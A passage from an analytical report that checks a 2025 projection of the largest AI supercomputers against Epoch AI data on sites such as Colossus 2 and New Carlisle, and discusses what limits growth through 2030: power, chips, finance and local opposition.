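The published table has a small timing error. Its first projected row is for June 2026, 15 months after Colossus's entry, but Pilz and colleagues applied only one year's growth to it. The exact calculation uses 1.25 years:

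- Performance: 200,000 × 2.5^1.25 ≈ 630,000 H100-equivalents
- Chips: 200,000 × 1.6^1.25 ≈ 360,000
- Power: 300 MW × 2.0^1.25 ≈ 710 MW
- Hardware cost: $7 billion × 1.9^1.25 ≈ $16 billion

Each later row builds on the one before it, so the whole table is three months behind the trend. Each performance value is therefore about a fifth too low.

| Date | H100-equivalents | Chips | Facility power | Hardware cost |
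|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, published | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2026, exact | 630,000 | 360,000 | 710 MW | $16 billion |
| June 2028, published | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2028, exact | 3.9 million | 920,000 | 2.9 GW | $56 billion |
| June 2030, published | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |
| June 2030, exact | 25 million | 2.4 million | 11 GW | $200 billion |

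Anyone who scores the projection against the published June 2026 row will therefore exaggerate how far reality has run ahead of it.

### The score so far

Colossus 2 held the record for computing capacity at both of the dates below. The trend columns use exact dates.

| | Trend, June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Trend, end of November 2026 | Colossus 2, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
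| H100-equivalents | 630,000 | 1,112,000 | 990,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Chips | 360,000 | 440,000 | 460,000 | about 550,000 |
| Facility power | 710 MW | 1,040–1,320 MW | 1,010 MW | 1,370–1,740 MW |
| Hardware cost | $16 billion | $25 billion | $22 billion | $32 billion |

The projection was for facility power, but Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 by IT power, at 1,246 MW. The ranges come from multiplying this figure by two values of PUE, the ratio of facility power to IT power. The 2025 study used 1.10, and Epoch AI's default for such a site is 1.4. The table calculates hardware cost from Epoch AI's current figure of $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, because Epoch AI's published total for the site includes the buildings.

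At the end of November, the record holder, Colossus 2, had about 1.5 times the projected performance and hardware cost, 1.4 to 1.7 times the projected power, and 1.2 times the projected number of chips. Each of its chips is equivalent to at least 2.5 H100s, compared with the 2.2 or so that the trend implied for that date. More chips and faster chips therefore contributed about equally to the extra performance.

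How far the record exceeds the trend depends heavily on the date of comparison. At the end of May 2026, New Carlisle had 686,000 H100-equivalents, 9% above the trend. A few weeks later, SpaceX switched on at least 220,000 more chips in Memphis, which raised the record to 77% above the trend. If SpaceX already had all 550,000 chips running in June, the record was more than twice the trend. A comparison with one record-holder can't show whether the typical leading system, whose growth the 2.5 figure describes, has also sped up.

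Pilz and colleagues noted that the growth rates of company-owned systems would give higher projections. The catalogue's rate for company systems, measured at 8-bit precision, is 3.17 times a year. This gives a forecast of 1.51 million H100-equivalents for the end of November 2026, within 3% of the current estimate for Colossus 2. The closeness of the match is partly luck, given the errors in that estimate. Still, this rate would have predicted the record well, and the headline projection used a lower one.

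### Why chip counts make poor forecasts

Of the four predictions, the one for the number of chips looks the most accurate, but only because Colossus 2 contains NVIDIA chips. Comparing the prediction with New Carlisle gives a very different result.

In October 2025, Amazon had nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips running at New Carlisle. Epoch AI counts them as about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6 per chip. Extrapolating the trend to that month gives 270,000 chips with a combined performance of 360,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle therefore had nearly twice as many chips as projected but about a sixth less performance.

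By March 2026 the site had grown to 686,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about 1.14 million Trainium2 chips. The trend does not reach that many chips until late 2028. The industry was therefore more than two years ahead of the projection in chip count, but only a few months ahead in performance.

The New York Times' *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* reports that Amazon packs in twice as many chips as it would with more complex ones because it believes this gives more computing power for the same electricity. In peak performance per megawatt, New Carlisle's first buildings slightly beat Colossus 1 but are well behind Colossus 2. The two million chips forecast for 2030 would provide 1.2 million H100-equivalents if they were all Trainium2s, or 5 million if they were the chips now in Memphis. The trend requires 20 million H100-equivalents or more.

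### Small differences in growth, large differences by 2030

Epoch AI's simulations for the record site gave growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, with a main estimate of 3.3. Over four years, that range compounds to between about 28 and 677 times. The last column starts from Colossus 2's 1.475 million H100-equivalents in November 2026.

| Yearly factor | Growth over four years | Largest site in November 2030 (H100-equivalents) |
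|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 28 times | 41 million |
| 2.5 | 39 times | 58 million |
| 3.3 | 119 times | 175 million |
| 5.1 | 677 times | 1 billion |

The highest result is 24 times the lowest. Even the lowest would give one site more computing capacity than all the AI chips sold worldwide up to mid-2026, which total about 33 million H100-equivalents.

Power is a useful check on whether such numbers are plausible. The IT power of the largest site has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2024. Four more years at that rate would bring the largest site to 35 GW, more than twice the present combined capacity of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. That growth started from sites of a few hundred megawatts and is much harder to repeat from more than a gigawatt.

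### What companies are building for 2027 and 2028

For the next year or two, a list of construction projects is a better guide than a growth rate, because large sites take time to build and are visible in satellite images long before they open. Work at Colossus 2 began in February 2025, and the site passed 1 GW of facility power about 16 months later. New Carlisle took 25 months to reach that level, and Abilene took about 29. Any site that will take the record before the end of 2027 should therefore already be visible, unless another company builds as fast as SpaceX built Colossus 2.

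In June 2026 Epoch AI concluded from its list that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected the record to return to its trend around the end of 2027, when two very large sites were due to open, and thought faster growth than the trend was unlikely before the end of 2028. The table shows its current projections for the five sites with the largest planned IT power.

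| Site | Owner | Planned IT power | H100-equivalents | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 4.5 million | Second quarter of 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million | First quarter of 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 MW | – | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW | 4.1 million | January 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,531 MW | 1.8 million | First quarter of 2027 |

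Hyperion would not quite bring the largest site back to Epoch AI's trend. Growing at 3.3 times a year, the trend line reaches about 5.3 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, and Hyperion would open about a fifth below that. In October 2027, just before the two large sites open, the line is at 3.9 million, and the largest site expected by then, Google's Goodnight, has half that.

The planned sites closely match the slower 2025 trend. Fairwater Wisconsin's planned 2,263 MW of IT power is equivalent to about 2.7 GW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.2, compared with 2.9 GW on the trend for June 2028. Its projected computing capacity of 4.5 million H100-equivalents is 15% above the trend's 3.9 million. If these plans hold, the record would be well above the 2025 projection in 2026 and close to it again in 2028.

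These capacity figures depend heavily on chips that have not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) implies about 2,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than double Colossus 2's current figure. If its chips were only as efficient as those in Colossus 2, Hyperion would open with 1.9 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.1 million. The power forecasts are more certain because permits and substations limit a site's power regardless of which chips it uses.

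One of the two sites on which the expected return to trend depends already looks late. In June, Epoch AI projected that data centre developer QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026 and 3.5 million a year later. The campus is not among the five largest sites in the late November version of the database, where the fifth-largest has 769,000. Either construction is behind schedule or Epoch AI has lowered its estimate.

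### How the forecasts of November 2025 turned out

When Epoch AI launched its site database on 4 November 2025, it predicted when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The last column converts Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power to facility power, using a PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for SpaceXAI. For Abilene, the conversion uses 147 MW per building.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Outcome by the end of November 2026 |
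|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Not reached, about 760 MW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached, about 810 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimated) |

All five campuses were late, three by two to four months and the other two by at least six. But three of the five passed 1 GW within the year, and in early 2025 nobody had publicly reported a campus that large.

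Colossus 2 shows that size can be easier to predict than timing. Epoch AI forecast 1.4 million H100-equivalents for 2026, and the current estimate is 1.475 million. The trend from Colossus gave 990,000 for the same date, about a third below that estimate. The schedule came from xAI, which allowed 12 months from the start of construction to 1 GW. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported an even more optimistic view from SemiAnalysis, that the site, then at 200 MW, could reach a gigawatt about three months later. In January 2026 it had only 239 MW of IT power running, according to Epoch AI.

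Even current capacity was hard to estimate at Abilene. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put operating capacity at 0.6 GW, or four buildings. Days later, Oracle announced that 200 MW was running, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) now dates the opening of the third and fourth buildings to late May. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Oracle has given no date for the last two, and the November date is inferred from satellite images in which building 8 looked in March much as building 3 had looked seven months before it opened.

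The planned size of Abilene also changed. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI had planned to expand the campus to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took an adjacent 900 MW site. The same land may end up with nearly as many chips as planned, but split between two sites with different owners and users.

Hyperion's forecast has moved least, perhaps because its opening is still over a year away. The first phase is due in January 2028, as it was a year ago. Epoch AI originally projected 5 million H100-equivalents for the completed project, whereas its current projection of 4.1 million covers only the first phase. Meta says the site will eventually have 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that this will happen at the Louisiana campus alone. The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* describes plans for ten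 gas-fired plants with a combined output of more than 7 GW. It puts the total cost above $200 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $62 billion for the 1.6 GW first phase.

The plan for Fairwater Wisconsin has been scaled back and delayed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast 3.3 GW by late 2027, but described this as more speculative than the organisation's other estimates. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects the equivalent of about 2.7 GW in the second quarter of 2028. The expected cost has fallen from over $100 billion to $86 billion. The first phase, due in March 2026, opened about a month late.

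Delays like these matter because the trend is steep. If the record grows 3.3 times a year, a site that opens four months late is a third smaller relative to the trend than it would have been on time. Even forecasts made days ahead can be months off. On 11 June 2026, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle's next two buildings to be running by 21 June, but it now dates them to October.

### From proposals to working sites

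Construction lists run out in about 2028. Beyond that date there are mostly announcements, which are far less reliable.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 proposals since 2021 for campuses above 100 MW, totaling 306 GW. Companies proposed 181 GW of this in 2025, twice as much as in 2024. Uptime expects developers to build half of the projects, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that users will draw only about 77 GW.

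That multiplication leaves out the power from completed projects that fall short of full size. If half of the completed projects reach full size and the others reach 60%, the total is 40% of the proposed power. To get a quarter, Uptime must be assuming that the undersized projects contribute almost nothing, or allowing for other losses, such as idle equipment. Still, the record of older proposals supports a large discount. Of those from 2021 to 2024, only 12% had any part running in January 2026, while 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled and developers had cancelled another 3%.

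GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) describes some proposals as "phantom data centers", whose developers request electricity without firm plans to build. A developer has good reason to request the same power from several utilities and use the first connection available, so one future site would be counted several times.

The seven largest AI campuses on Uptime's list add up to 45 GW. Only one, an 11 GW project near Amarillo, Texas, is big enough for the 9 GW machine that Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2030. Applying Uptime's average to all seven reduces their total to about 11 GW. A 9 GW site in June 2030 would also be more than three times the size of Fairwater Wisconsin, only two years after that site's planned completion.

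Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals in the first half of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025.

### Power and grid connections

Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main limit on growth. They thought a 2 GW system was feasible in 2028, but that a 9 GW system in 2030 would face severe problems with permits and equipment.

The leading companies have so far found enough power to exceed the trend, often by generating it themselves. A company that can pay for generation as well as chips is not necessarily held back by a slow utility. xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. The seven giant campuses on Uptime's list would all have their own power plants.

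On-site power has not removed the delays, however. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that power at xAI's sites has lagged behind computing equipment, so the company has had to bring chips into use in stages. Turbines and transformers also have waiting lists. Most developers still depend on the grid, and about two-thirds of the 2025 proposals in Uptime's data would rely on it alone.

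The International Energy Agency's projections imply slower growth. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that the agency expects data centres worldwide to use 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. The agency says that delayed grid connections and shortages of power equipment are holding back construction, and that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) puts 2025 consumption at about 485 TWh.

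The share for AI can be turned into a rough number of gigawatts:

- Increase for AI: 0.75 × (1,000 − 485) ≈ 386 TWh a year
- Average power: 386 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 44 GW
- Capacity, if sites use 70% of it on average: 44 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 63 GW

The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW at full load. Adding 63 GW over five years would roughly triple that, a growth rate of about 1.25 times a year. The power needs of the leading systems in the catalogue grew faster, doubling every year.

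A 9 GW supercomputer could still fit within the IEA's total, so global electricity supply does not rule it out. But it would need about a tenth of the world's AI power capacity, well above Colossus 2's current share, and the difficulty is delivering that much power to one place.

### Chip supply

Chip supply looked like a smaller obstacle in 2025, and still does. Pilz and colleagues estimated that manufacturers would produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips a year by 2030. A supercomputer with two million chips would need between 1% and 27% of a year's output.

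Epoch AI's sales data show 2.7 million chips delivered in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of nearly 11 million. That rate is already above the bottom of the range for 2030, but it includes Google's and Amazon's chips, while the 2025 estimate started from NVIDIA's H100 alone. At that rate, two million chips would be less than a fifth of one year's sales.

Performance is the harder requirement. Two million chips would deliver 20 million H100-equivalents only if each one matched ten H100s at 16-bit precision, about four times the speed of the chips in Colossus 2. Using more chips could make up for slower ones but would raise the power demand further.

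Component shortages could slow growth. The IEA lists memory and chip packaging, which joins processors to their memory, as currently in short supply. Recent sales growth has also come mainly from better chips rather than more chips. One company could still outbid others for a larger share of the limited supply.

### Finance

A complete 9 GW site would cost close to $300 billion. Pilz and colleagues put the total at $290 billion, with $200 billion for hardware and $10 billion per gigawatt for the facility. Epoch AI's rate of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power gives $270 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the industry's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. One such site would cost less than a third of that, spread over several years of construction.

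The strongest evidence that money is available comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of Anthropic. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, the company announced plans to spend $50 billion on computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt for the project.

Most of the money, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for this one deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the equipment. Broadcom, which earns money from every TPU system sold, would then cover any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

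Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. The difference is modest for a company with such a short financial history, and part of it compensates these lenders for being repaid last.

Demand has grown along with the borrowing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Customers wanted more than the company could supply, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that they were running into usage limits and outages. Broadcom and the lenders say they want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of computing by 2028.

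These arrangements are vulnerable to a fall in demand for AI, which would probably reduce Anthropic's income, the resale value of its chips and the profits of the suppliers backing the loans all at the same time. Another problem, according to Axios, is that an AI company has to buy capacity before it knows how much its customers will want. Buying too much would wipe out its profit margins.

In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of the largest buyers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on savings, loans or new shares. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of chips. Its discussion featured executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that find it harder to borrow than Microsoft or Amazon does.

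Investors became more nervous in the autumn. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026) reports a second month of heavy losses, and the PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) lists worries about financing and returns on AI spending. Epoch AI's study was published in August, before these losses, so its conclusion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit needs testing again.

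The fall may not affect sites due by 2028, because much of their money is already committed. Anthropic's lenders, for example, have agreed to release funds in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by the summer of 2027. New projects are more vulnerable. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year to run each gigawatt of IT power, a 9 GW site would cost about $64 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. An AI company could afford that only if its sales kept growing quickly.

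### Local opposition

Pilz and colleagues briefly mentioned community opposition as a possible obstacle to a 9 GW site, and it has since become a much larger one. On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reports that they sided against the industry almost every time. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

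Local officials can also delay projects without a vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission postponed a decision on an Amazon data centre because of unanswered questions, GlobeSt reported.

The votes are unlikely to affect the record for the largest supercomputer before 2028, because the sites that could take it are already under construction. They matter more for 2030, since a campus opening that year would normally need its land and permits by about 2028. A very large campus also affects more people and needs more power lines than several smaller ones do. Developers can still look for towns that want the tax revenue, but near-total defeat across ten states suggests that such towns are getting harder to find.

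They can also build abroad. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that North America's share of proposed capacity fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Total proposed capacity stayed near its record level. The shift began before the November votes, and Uptime links it to more announcements of gigawatt campuses outside America.

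### Training across several sites

Several of these limits apply to a place rather than a company. A developer that cannot get 9 GW in one county may be able to get 1 GW in each of nine counties, and Pilz and colleagues expected companies to respond to power shortages this way.

Training across distant campuses is difficult because the links between them are slower than those inside a building. Developers can pay for very fast fibre connections. They can also have each campus train separately for many steps before sharing its changes, which needs less bandwidth but can make each training step less effective.

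The pressure to train across campuses at full scale is growing. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run in late 2027 could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Its June 2026 projections show only QTS Cedar Rapids reaching that size by then, and that site appears to be running late. Limits on the length of training runs add to the pressure. If runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, the largest in 2030 could last 16 months, which Pilz and colleagues consider longer than is efficient. Once developers stop lengthening their runs, their computing capacity will have to grow faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

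Companies already buy computing capacity in this distributed form. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Amazon had spread a million Trainium2 chips for Anthropic across Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi. At 0.6 H100-equivalents each, the chips totaled 600,000 H100-equivalents, while the largest single site that month had 370,000. Most of the chips served users, so they were not one training cluster. However, a ranking of sites counted only the half in Indiana.

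Anthropic's borrowing follows the same pattern. The $15.2 billion of construction debt in Epoch AI's study pays for five sites with a combined 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Together they would have more capacity than Colossus 2 has today, but the largest has only 430 MW, so none would come near the record.

OpenAI's plans are larger still. Epoch AI projects that the seven American Stargate sites will together exceed 9 GW by 2029, a year earlier than Pilz and colleagues projected for a single supercomputer of that size. If OpenAI could train one model across all seven sites, they would function as the projected supercomputer, though the record for the largest single site might have barely increased. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest measuring each company's total computing capacity instead. That would better indicate what a developer could train, but it requires information about who uses which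 chips, which satellite images cannot show.
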